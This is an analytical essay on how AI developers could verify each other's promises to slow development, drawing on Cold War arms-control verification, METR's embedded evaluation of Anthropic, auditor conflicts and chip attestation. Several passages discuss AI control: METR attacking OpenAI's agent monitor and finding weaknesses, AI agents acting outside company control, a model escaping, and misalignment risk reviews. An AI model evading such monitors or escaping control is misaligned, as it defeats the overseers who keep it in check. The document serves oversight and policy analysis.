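If the livelier version is right, one adviser acted without first getting his country's rulers to agree. That makes the project's legitimacy doubtful, which is easy to overlook because the results were good. People would object if an AI company's chief scientist let a rival's engineers into a data centre and told the board afterwards, even if the engineers found nothing wrong.

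The project was also fragile because it depended on Velikhov. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), written after his death, calls him the most important technical contributor to Gorbachev's efforts to end the arms race, and it is hard to name anyone who could have replaced him in 1986. NRDC seems to have understood the danger of depending on private goodwill, because it offered to turn the project over to the US government.

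Velikhov repeated the method with cruise missiles at sea. American negotiators had said that nobody could tell nuclear-armed ones from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. In July 1989 Velikhov borrowed a Soviet missile cruiser for a day, and a helicopter carrying a Soviet detector picked up neutrons from a warhead on the ship at a distance of 70 metres.

The most valuable idea to come out of these exchanges may have been a way to dispose of warhead uranium, which had nothing to do with detection. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to a senior Soviet nuclear official that his country could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. The eventual deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads. Neff's suggestion started the process, but the American and Russian governments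 had to negotiate the deal and keep it going for twenty years.

### Tainted meat in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, more than 60 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence agencies came to suspect a leak from a military laboratory there. If the laboratory was making biological weapons, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which provided for no routine inspections. Soviet officials said that people had eaten meat from infected animals.

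The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of a ban on biological weapons, to look at its evidence. He was sceptical because much of it was second-hand and an American professor who had been living in the city reported nothing unusual (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). His doubts probably grew when another American accusation he had helped to investigate, that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, turned out to be unsubstantiated.

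From 1983 Meselson asked repeatedly for permission to investigate in the Soviet Union, and in 1986 Pugwash got him as far as Moscow. Its secretary-general, Martin Kaplan, passed his request to a Soviet ambassador on 7 July, and the invitation came on 23 August (Meselson, 1986, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*). Four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak told him there had been 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed them all to a single 29-ton lot of animal feed made from badly sterilised slaughterhouse waste. They showed him 14 autopsy photographs and said that the inner surface of the victims' lungs was undamaged in every case.

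In April 1988 three Soviet doctors, including two whom Meselson had met, repeated the Soviet account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. That September, in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called the account "plausible and consistent" with what was known about earlier outbreaks. He asked for more evidence, including tissue samples and interviews with survivors, and wanted the Soviets to open the laboratory to foreign scientists. But he thought further Soviet documents might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

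The explanation was false. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, said the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city the following month. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, still had preserved tissue from 42 of the victims. All 42 had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest and only nine had it in the nodes around the gut, so these victims had breathed the anthrax in (Meselson, 1993, *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*).

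In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced the outbreak to a military laboratory. They interviewed families and survivors, and read the grave markers in the part of a cemetery set aside for the victims. They identified both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, 60 of whom had probably been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the laboratory. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

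The date came from five patients who lived and worked outside the area but had attended army reserve classes inside it, beginning on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday, but came from that direction less than 2% of the time during the rest of April. The first patients fell ill on 4 April.

The Soviet doctors had said that almost a third of the intestinal cases were workers at one ceramics factory, and they blamed an infected carcass on sale there. Checking the factory's location on a map should have cast doubt on this explanation, because the factory was directly downwind of the laboratory.

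Meselson had spent several days questioning people who knew a great deal about the outbreak, but Soviet officials would have blamed the meat whether or not the laboratory had leaked. Suppose someone thought a leak was 50% likely, and that officials were certain to blame meat if there was no leak and 95% likely to do so if there was. Hearing them blame meat should lower the estimate only to about 49%. The photographs and case numbers deserved more weight, but the same officials had chosen what to show him.

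Some of the doctors may have believed what they told him. Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated patients in Sverdlovsk and interpreted for Meselson in Moscow, later joined his team and helped write the 1994 paper. A relationship that began with a false account also helped to correct it. But the correction had to wait until the Soviet Union collapsed, and it depended on tissue and weather records rather than personal relationships. Meselson accepted the result, telling reporters, "This is definitive proof," according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

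American intelligence was right about the leak, although early reports of a thousand deaths were far too high. Wampler and Blanton note that even the Reagan administration's accusations understated the Soviet weapons programme as a whole. Outsiders learned much of this from a defector who had helped run the programme.

### "Trust, but verify"

When Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" at the signing of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, Gorbachev complained that he repeated it at every meeting. The advice is slightly odd, because a person who can verify everything has no need to trust, but the treaty shows how trust and verification can fit together.

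Each side gave the other a list of its land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors checked the lists and watched crews destroy the missiles. They could also make short-notice visits to bases and other listed sites, up to 20 a year at first and fewer later. In 1963 the two countries had failed to agree on whether to allow three visits a year or seven. Resident teams also watched the gates of one missile plant in each country. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection.

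But the inspectors did not track the warheads. Von Hippel and colleagues recall a Reagan administration official telling the Senate that the treaty left warheads out because verifying their destruction would be too intrusive. Each government had to accept that the other might reuse its warheads, but could tolerate this because a warhead without its missile was much less threatening. A pacing agreement might leave similar gaps. An evaluator could confirm that a company had delayed a large training run without seeing what its researchers learned from small experiments in the meantime. Whether rivals could tolerate that would depend on how much the small experiments mattered.

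Scientists helped clear the way for the treaty, though how much they helped is hard to judge. Gorbachev had insisted that missile cuts be tied to limits on Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defence. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, argued at a forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should drop this condition. Von Hippel and a colleague had discussed this with Sakharov in his apartment three days earlier. The KGB had bugged the apartment and sent Gorbachev a transcript, and somebody, presumably Gorbachev, underlined parts of it. By the end of the month Gorbachev had dropped the condition for the missiles covered by the treaty, but von Hippel says other people were privately giving him the same advice.

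### Did the scientists change policy?

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists and other activists with contacts across the Cold War divide influenced Soviet policy, including on nuclear testing and missile defence. He attributes their uneven success to how each government worked. Very few people could reach a Soviet leader, but an idea that reached him could become policy quickly. Americans could reach members of Congress and officials far more easily, but so could their opponents, who could block an idea at many points. The seismic project fits this explanation well, since Velikhov had to persuade one man, while American supporters of a test ban needed six years to win a Senate majority.

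The historian Paul Rubinson is more doubtful, at least about the United States. In *Redefining Science* (2016), he argues that the American government largely resisted the scientists who opposed nuclear weapons. It accepted their technical advice but dismissed moral objections as unscientific, and many of them made only technical arguments to be heard. On the Soviet side, the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline pushed Gorbachev to retreat from the Cold War. If so, Velikhov and his American friends may only have helped him do what he would have had to do anyway.

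Economic decline is a better explanation for Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race than for his decision to let an environmental group put seismometers around his test site. A modest version of Evangelista's claim survives the criticism. Back-channels can give a willing leader ideas, technical methods and something to show his opponents, but they did much less when a leader was unwilling. The Reagan administration also had access to the recordings from Kazakhstan, and it kept testing. Much of the evidence about 1986 also comes from participants, who tend to remember their own contributions best.

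AI companies are more like the Soviet Union than the United States in this respect, because persuading one powerful chief executive could change a company's policy within weeks. But Zuckerberg would not support pacing just because Meta's scientists had friends at Anthropic.

### Talking to China

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are AI's version of Pugwash. They began in England in October 2023, when leading Western and Chinese computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met to discuss extreme risks. In Beijing the following March, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They compared their work to scientific cooperation during the Cold War. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that others could verify.

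These statements have created some common vocabulary, and the meetings have let people get to know each other, much as the early Pugwash conferences did. It is unclear whether any of the Chinese participants has the kind of access Velikhov had. Yao is eminent enough that Xi Jinping sent him a public letter in 2024, but getting foreign monitors into a data centre would take far more influence than that letter shows.

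The dialogues could copy the monitoring of 1986 as well as the meetings. An American and a Chinese university might each let the other's researchers monitor ordinary training runs on campus computers. The hosts would secretly run an extra computation during half of the runs, chosen at random, and both sides would later learn how often the visitors noticed. Neither side would have to reveal a valuable model. The organisers would probably face export controls and the kind of visa trouble NRDC had over its visitors to Nevada, but a good detection rate would persuade governments more than another statement.

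The two governments have meanwhile opened their own channel. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent, who took part in the talks, had said less than two weeks earlier that the Chinese wouldn't pause. The visit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

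On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the next round of talks was due by November. Amodei applauded the channel but argued that the United States should keep its export controls on China.

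The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline links offices rather than friends, so it should keep working when personnel change. It reduces delays but doesn't make either side more honest. If the superpowers had used theirs to discuss the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, the Americans would have received the false Soviet explanation, that tainted meat was to blame, sooner.

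An AI hotline would be more useful if the caller had to send something the other side could examine. A government reporting an escaped model could share samples of the code the model had used in its attacks, and the other government could test its own systems against them. The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Neither government can report what its companies haven't told it, or what those companies don't yet understand themselves, as was the case at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident.

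### Companies, countries and explosions

Unlike Velikhov and Cochran, safety researchers at rival AI companies work for employers that compete for the same customers. A researcher who tells a friend at another company when the next training run will start may be breaking her contract and helping a competitor, and she may own shares that would lose value as a result. In other ways, coordination is easier for the companies. American developers answer to the same courts and the same government, whereas no authority stood above the superpowers. Their researchers also change jobs, go to the same conferences and often live in the same city, so they have little need for specially arranged meetings like the first Pugwash conference in Nova Scotia.

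The bigger difference is that a nuclear test is physically easier to detect than a training run. An underground explosion shakes the rock for hundreds of kilometres, whether or not the testers want it detected, so a month without seismic signs of an explosion at Semipalatinsk was good evidence that nobody had tested a sizeable bomb there. Data centres run constantly, and that activity doesn't show whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model.

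AI development therefore has more in common with Sverdlovsk than with Semipalatinsk. The anthrax work went on indoors, in a laboratory whose staff could plausibly say they were making vaccines. As Meselson noted in 1988, the American press had reported suspected biological weapons facilities in several Soviet cities, including Sverdlovsk, before the outbreak. But outsiders had no right to inspect them. Meselson and his colleagues later established that the spores had escaped from the military compound, and on which day, but not what people there had been doing with them. Investigators could similarly trace a cyberattack to an AI company and still not know what its researchers had been trying to build, unless someone let them inside to read the records.

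## Whether outside evaluators can see and say enough

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access", including access to its records, to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Amodei had promised this in September as the first step towards pacing that others could verify. Whether others can verify it depends on what METR can see and how much of that it can tell them.

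### The terms of 15 October

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools. Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analyses. But Anthropic has a contractual right to redact information from what the evaluators publish.

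If a company can veto an evaluator's report, outsiders may never learn that the report existed. A company that can only redact must let the rest be published. Under the approach to risk assessment that METR published on 14 October, METR can disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material.

METR had weaker terms only weeks earlier. Anthropic could review and edit METR's 1 September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, although METR approved the final version (METR, 2026).

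Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of this information would help malicious actors, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows evaluators the evidence and has them publish reasoned conclusions.

METR hopes to publish more than that. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to investigate, inside each developer, whether training may be hiding worse misbehaviour than the company has seen, whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

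*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives the fullest argument for publishing the evidence as well as the verdict. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should behave like scientists and produce new evidence. If evaluators published that evidence, outsiders would still have to trust them not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust them to get difficult judgements right, because outsiders could read the evidence and disagree. They could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one.

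### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best test of these hopes so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November and concerns speed, which matters most for pacing. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which companies sell model use), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

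The project tests Anthropic's new terms only in part, because it began two months before Anthropic announced them. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, although the access was better than METR had expected. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

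This estimate is based mainly on a composite score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks, adapting an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty differs between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. If an agreement limited each company to 1.5 times its historical rate, Anthropic could be well over the limit or safely under it, depending on choices that a reasonable statistician could make either way.

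METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that means it would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An evaluator who relied on interviews alone could have reached a badly exaggerated figure.

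### What readers have to take on METR's word

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to protect secrets that could help its competitors go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is respectable, because publishing methods for faster research would speed up the race that supporters of pacing want to slow, but it is also convenient for the company. Coe and Vaynman described the same difficulty in arms control, where an inspector who can see cheating can usually see other valuable things too.

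Readers can check some of METR's reasoning about benchmarks, because METR published the estimate, the interval and the alternatives, and anyone can test the models Anthropic has released. They can't check key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which METR listed in a table of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

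This is the biggest problem for claims about the future. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, so nobody outside can tell whether another team would have interpreted them the same way.

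METR in turn has to trust a good deal of what Anthropic tells it, since it worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with its staff. After its first review of one of the company's risk reports, in October 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but a rival that distrusted Anthropic would want to rule it out.

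METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been an innocent reason, but the decision may matter more for pacing than any of the redactions, because a rival who wanted to know whether Anthropic was really slowing down would probably ask for this figure first.

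The worked example shows how much damage this power can do. In it, verification had an 80% chance of detecting a developer that raced while its rival paced. With embedded evaluators, detection depends on whether they get the right records, interpret them correctly and are free to publish a clear verdict. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the rival learns of a violation 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. With a penalty of 10, a developer then needs to be about 86% sure that its rival will pace before it agrees to do the same, which is only slightly worse than the original 83%.

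Suppose a cheating developer can also withdraw the crucial question half the time. The chance of detection falls to about 36% and the expected penalty to 3.6 points. That is less than the 4 points a developer gains by racing alone, so it always does better by racing than by pacing, however much the rivals trust each other.

### Public and private versions

The public can learn from even a heavily redacted evaluation that a company is more confident in public than in private. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading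 indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the acceleration assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Without METR's review, the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring account.

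METR had reviewed another part of the same report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

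The terms of this review were much worse. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. But it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later, after giving METR much deeper access, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence about acceleration.

The difference probably arises because evidence of weak monitoring, though embarrassing, doesn't help a competitor build a better model, while evidence of how a company speeds up its research does. If this pattern holds, evaluators will be freer to discuss safety failures than research speed, which a pacing agreement would need them to report.

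### Gyges's objections

Four days after Amodei's September essay, Gyges (2026) said flatly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

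Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only a few of whom work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are worth money. Gyges traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the research centre that METR grew out of, and it funded a RAND Corporation programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

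Finally, METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. If METR's staff make themselves unwelcome, the company can simply ask them to leave.

The objection about money is fairly weak, because METR's *Updates* for August 2026 record commitments of around $71 million over six months. METR needs Anthropic's access much more than it needs Anthropic's tokens. The objection about social ties is harder to dismiss, but such ties are hard to avoid because few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know each other. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that an evaluator's expertise matters as well as its access. A team of complete strangers might be more independent but also easier to fool.

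One member of METR's team on the acceleration assessment had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

METR's record is the best evidence against the suggestion that it would go easy on friends. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found its evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anthropic gave METR more access later in the year, so METR's criticism hasn't led the company to shut it out so far. But in November METR noted, more or less in agreement with Gyges, that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

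Gyges also accuses METR of failing to correct Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. METR had disclaimed a similar role in 2024, saying it had not audited any model and didn't need to be an auditor to succeed.

Cotra wasn't answering Gyges, but her case for publishing the evidence is the strongest general reply. An evaluator's personal ties matter much less if anyone can read the evidence and reach a different conclusion. Cotra thinks METR came close to this in its report on the Hugging Face incident. METR didn't come close in November, when readers had to depend on the judgement of people whose independence Gyges doubts. Every redaction makes an evaluator's independence more important, so a company that wants to keep more secrets needs evaluators with fewer ties to it.

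### Who pays

Anthropic has also chosen an evaluator with plenty of staff. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes assessing the models' alignment and attacking their safeguards. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times METR's recent $71 million in commitments.

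This would largely answer the objection about staffing, but it would create a more ordinary conflict of interest. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed a business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. An Accenture evaluator who criticised Claude too harshly could hurt her firm's sales.

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test better than Accenture does. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the division that does the evaluating may feel less secure.

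Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron. In 2000 it earned about $52 million from the company, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen's staff had offices in Enron's building, which gave them something like embedded access. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting specialists, saw enough to object to several of Enron's methods, but Andersen had strong reasons not to listen. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off its work for the company. Enron went bankrupt that December.

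(Accenture was once Andersen's sister firm, but it had separated before the collapse and played no part in the audits.)

Such reasons can be strong. Suppose an evaluator earns $40 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh finding makes dismissal 30 percentage points more likely, reporting it costs the evaluator an average of 0.3 × 5 × $40 million, or $60 million. The evaluator would lose nothing by reporting it if the developer couldn't choose or dismiss its evaluator.

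The best evidence that this matters comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an environmental audit each year, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians check some of the measurements by repeating them. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

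Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

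Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A measurement at a chimney is also easier to repeat than a judgement about AI research. An evaluator who wanted to understate acceleration could choose an assumption that gave 1.4 instead of 1.9, and nobody could use an instrument to prove him wrong. The choice of evaluator therefore matters more for AI, because checking his work afterwards would reveal less.

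### Supervisors inside banks

There is decent evidence that bank supervisors, the comparison Amodei uses, do some good. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied an unintended loss of supervisors. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in several southern American states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisors chose not to go. The institutions it oversaw then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere.

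But supervisors can miss a great deal even when they have legal powers and staff on site. JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades made from its London office in 2012, while dozens of federal examiners were working inside the bank. Senate investigators found that the bank had omitted data about the responsible unit from its regular reports to its supervisor. The failure resembles METR's missing check on computing power, except that JPMorgan's regulators could punish the bank, which paid about $920 million in penalties the following year.

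Gyges somewhat exaggerates how distant supervisors are from the people they watch. In 2002 the lead federal examiner of Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for the bank. Congress later barred senior examiners from working for a bank within a year of supervising it. Nothing comparable restrains METR's staff, although the person who turned down Anthropic's offer did what such a rule would require.

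American bank supervision also shows that industry money isn't always a problem. National banks pay for their federal supervision through compulsory fees, but examiners don't have to win their business. The public sees very little of what examiners find, because their ratings of individual banks are confidential by law. This secrecy is tolerable partly because the examiners' agency can order a bank to change. METR can only publish its findings, so redactions weaken it much more.

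### What the other developers have allowed

A rival would want to know whether Anthropic's evaluators are good and whether every other company has them too. So far, access varies widely between companies.

| Developer | What it has given METR |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff; private versions of risk reports; a three-week test of its internal monitoring in early 2026 |
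| OpenAI | A place inside for the Hugging Face investigation; a three-week test of its internal monitoring; pre-release evaluations |
| Google | Participation in a pilot assessment in early 2026 |
| Meta | Participation in the same pilot |
| xAI | Access to models and free tokens |

The pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessed the danger that AI agents inside the four companies might operate outside the companies' control. It reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

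OpenAI has gone furthest after Anthropic. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR hasn't verified this. Altman promised in September to admit embedded evaluators as well. The other companies may soon come closer, because the White House accord gives them until 31 December to hire an external auditor, but an auditor hired by Google or Meta would be in the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the experiment.

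### Terms that a rival could rely on

The developer and its evaluators should agree on the questions at the start, and the developer shouldn't be able to withdraw one without the evaluators' consent. For pacing, the questions should cover how the company divides its computing power, when each large training run starts and ends, and when staff get access to each new model. METR already had the staff access dates for Anthropic's models, and Brinsa counts them among the most useful facts in the assessment, because a model can be helping to build its successor months before the public hears of it. Evaluators also need the original logs rather than the company's summaries.

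A developer could keep its right to redact evidence about research methods but give up the right to redact an evaluator's verdict on whether it kept a specific promise. For example, checking whether Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model for research requires only two dates, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from them about building a better model. If the developer redacts evidence, its rivals could nominate a second evaluator to read the missing parts and state publicly whether they support the conclusion. Redactions could also expire after a year or so, since a research secret that old would probably be worth little.

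The Gujarat rules for funding would transfer fairly easily. Every frontier developer would pay into a common pool, and a body that none of them controlled would assign the evaluators, set their fees and have other teams repeat some of the work. Barring evaluators from taking jobs at a company for a year after they evaluate it would deal with offers like the one Anthropic made. There are so few qualified evaluators that the assignments would never be very random, but a developer at least could not dismiss the team that criticised it.

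Anthropic could test now how far readers should rely on an evaluator's judgement when the evidence behind it is redacted. It could show the same unredacted evidence to three teams working independently and ask each how much Anthropic's research had sped up. If all three estimated a speedup of about 2 times, rivals could reasonably accept a single team's estimate next time. If the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, the finding would depend largely on which team was chosen, and no rival should slow down because of it.

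## What hardware and cryptography can prove about AI development

When METR estimated how much Anthropic's research had sped up, it relied on Anthropic's own records of computers Anthropic controlled. A more independent evaluator would have had to rely on them too. Engineers have therefore been looking for evidence that comes from the chips themselves or follows from mathematics, so that a company can't edit it.

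### How remote attestation works

Suppose Google wants to know whether a machine in one of OpenAI's data centres is running a monitoring program that the two companies agreed on. Remote attestation would let Google find out without sending anyone:

1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it burns in a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to read out. It also signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
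2. As the machine starts up, the chip computes a hash of the software it is loading. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different code.
3. Google sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together, using its secret key.
5. Google uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that a genuine chip signed the reply. It then checks that the reply contains its random number and that the hash matches the agreed program.

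Without the random number, OpenAI could save an honest reply on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and send the old reply on Friday.

Some of this technology is already on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused in at manufacture, checks the signature on its firmware and supports remote attestation. Cloud companies use such features to reassure customers who share machines. An agreement between rivals needs stronger protections, because the chip's owner has both a reason to cheat and physical access to the chip. People with such access have broken the protections on secure hardware before.

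If the reply passes, Google no longer has to take OpenAI's word for what the machine is running. But it has to trust Nvidia, which could certify a key that was never inside a chip. It also has to trust whoever reviewed the program, because the hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it is free of hidden flaws. Publishing the source code helps, because anyone can then read it, build the program and check that the hashes match.

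The manufacturer may not be neutral, either. Google designs its own AI chips and rents them to Anthropic. If OpenAI wanted to check Google's work, or Anthropic's work on Google's chips, it would be relying on a certificate from Google. Nvidia is more neutral between the developers, though it would probably sell fewer chips if they all slowed down.

The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December also cast doubt on attestation, which depends on digital signatures. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms. If these include the ones chips use to sign their replies, someone might be able to forge a reply, and a manufacturer can't easily replace a key it has burned into millions of chips.

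One group of proposals is meant to make the hardware harder to attack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret key and could also blow tiny fuses, leaving the chip permanently useless. The second processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends making the rules updatable, since AI changes quickly. But whoever controlled the updates could change what every such chip was allowed to do, so buyers would want to know who that was and whom they answered to.

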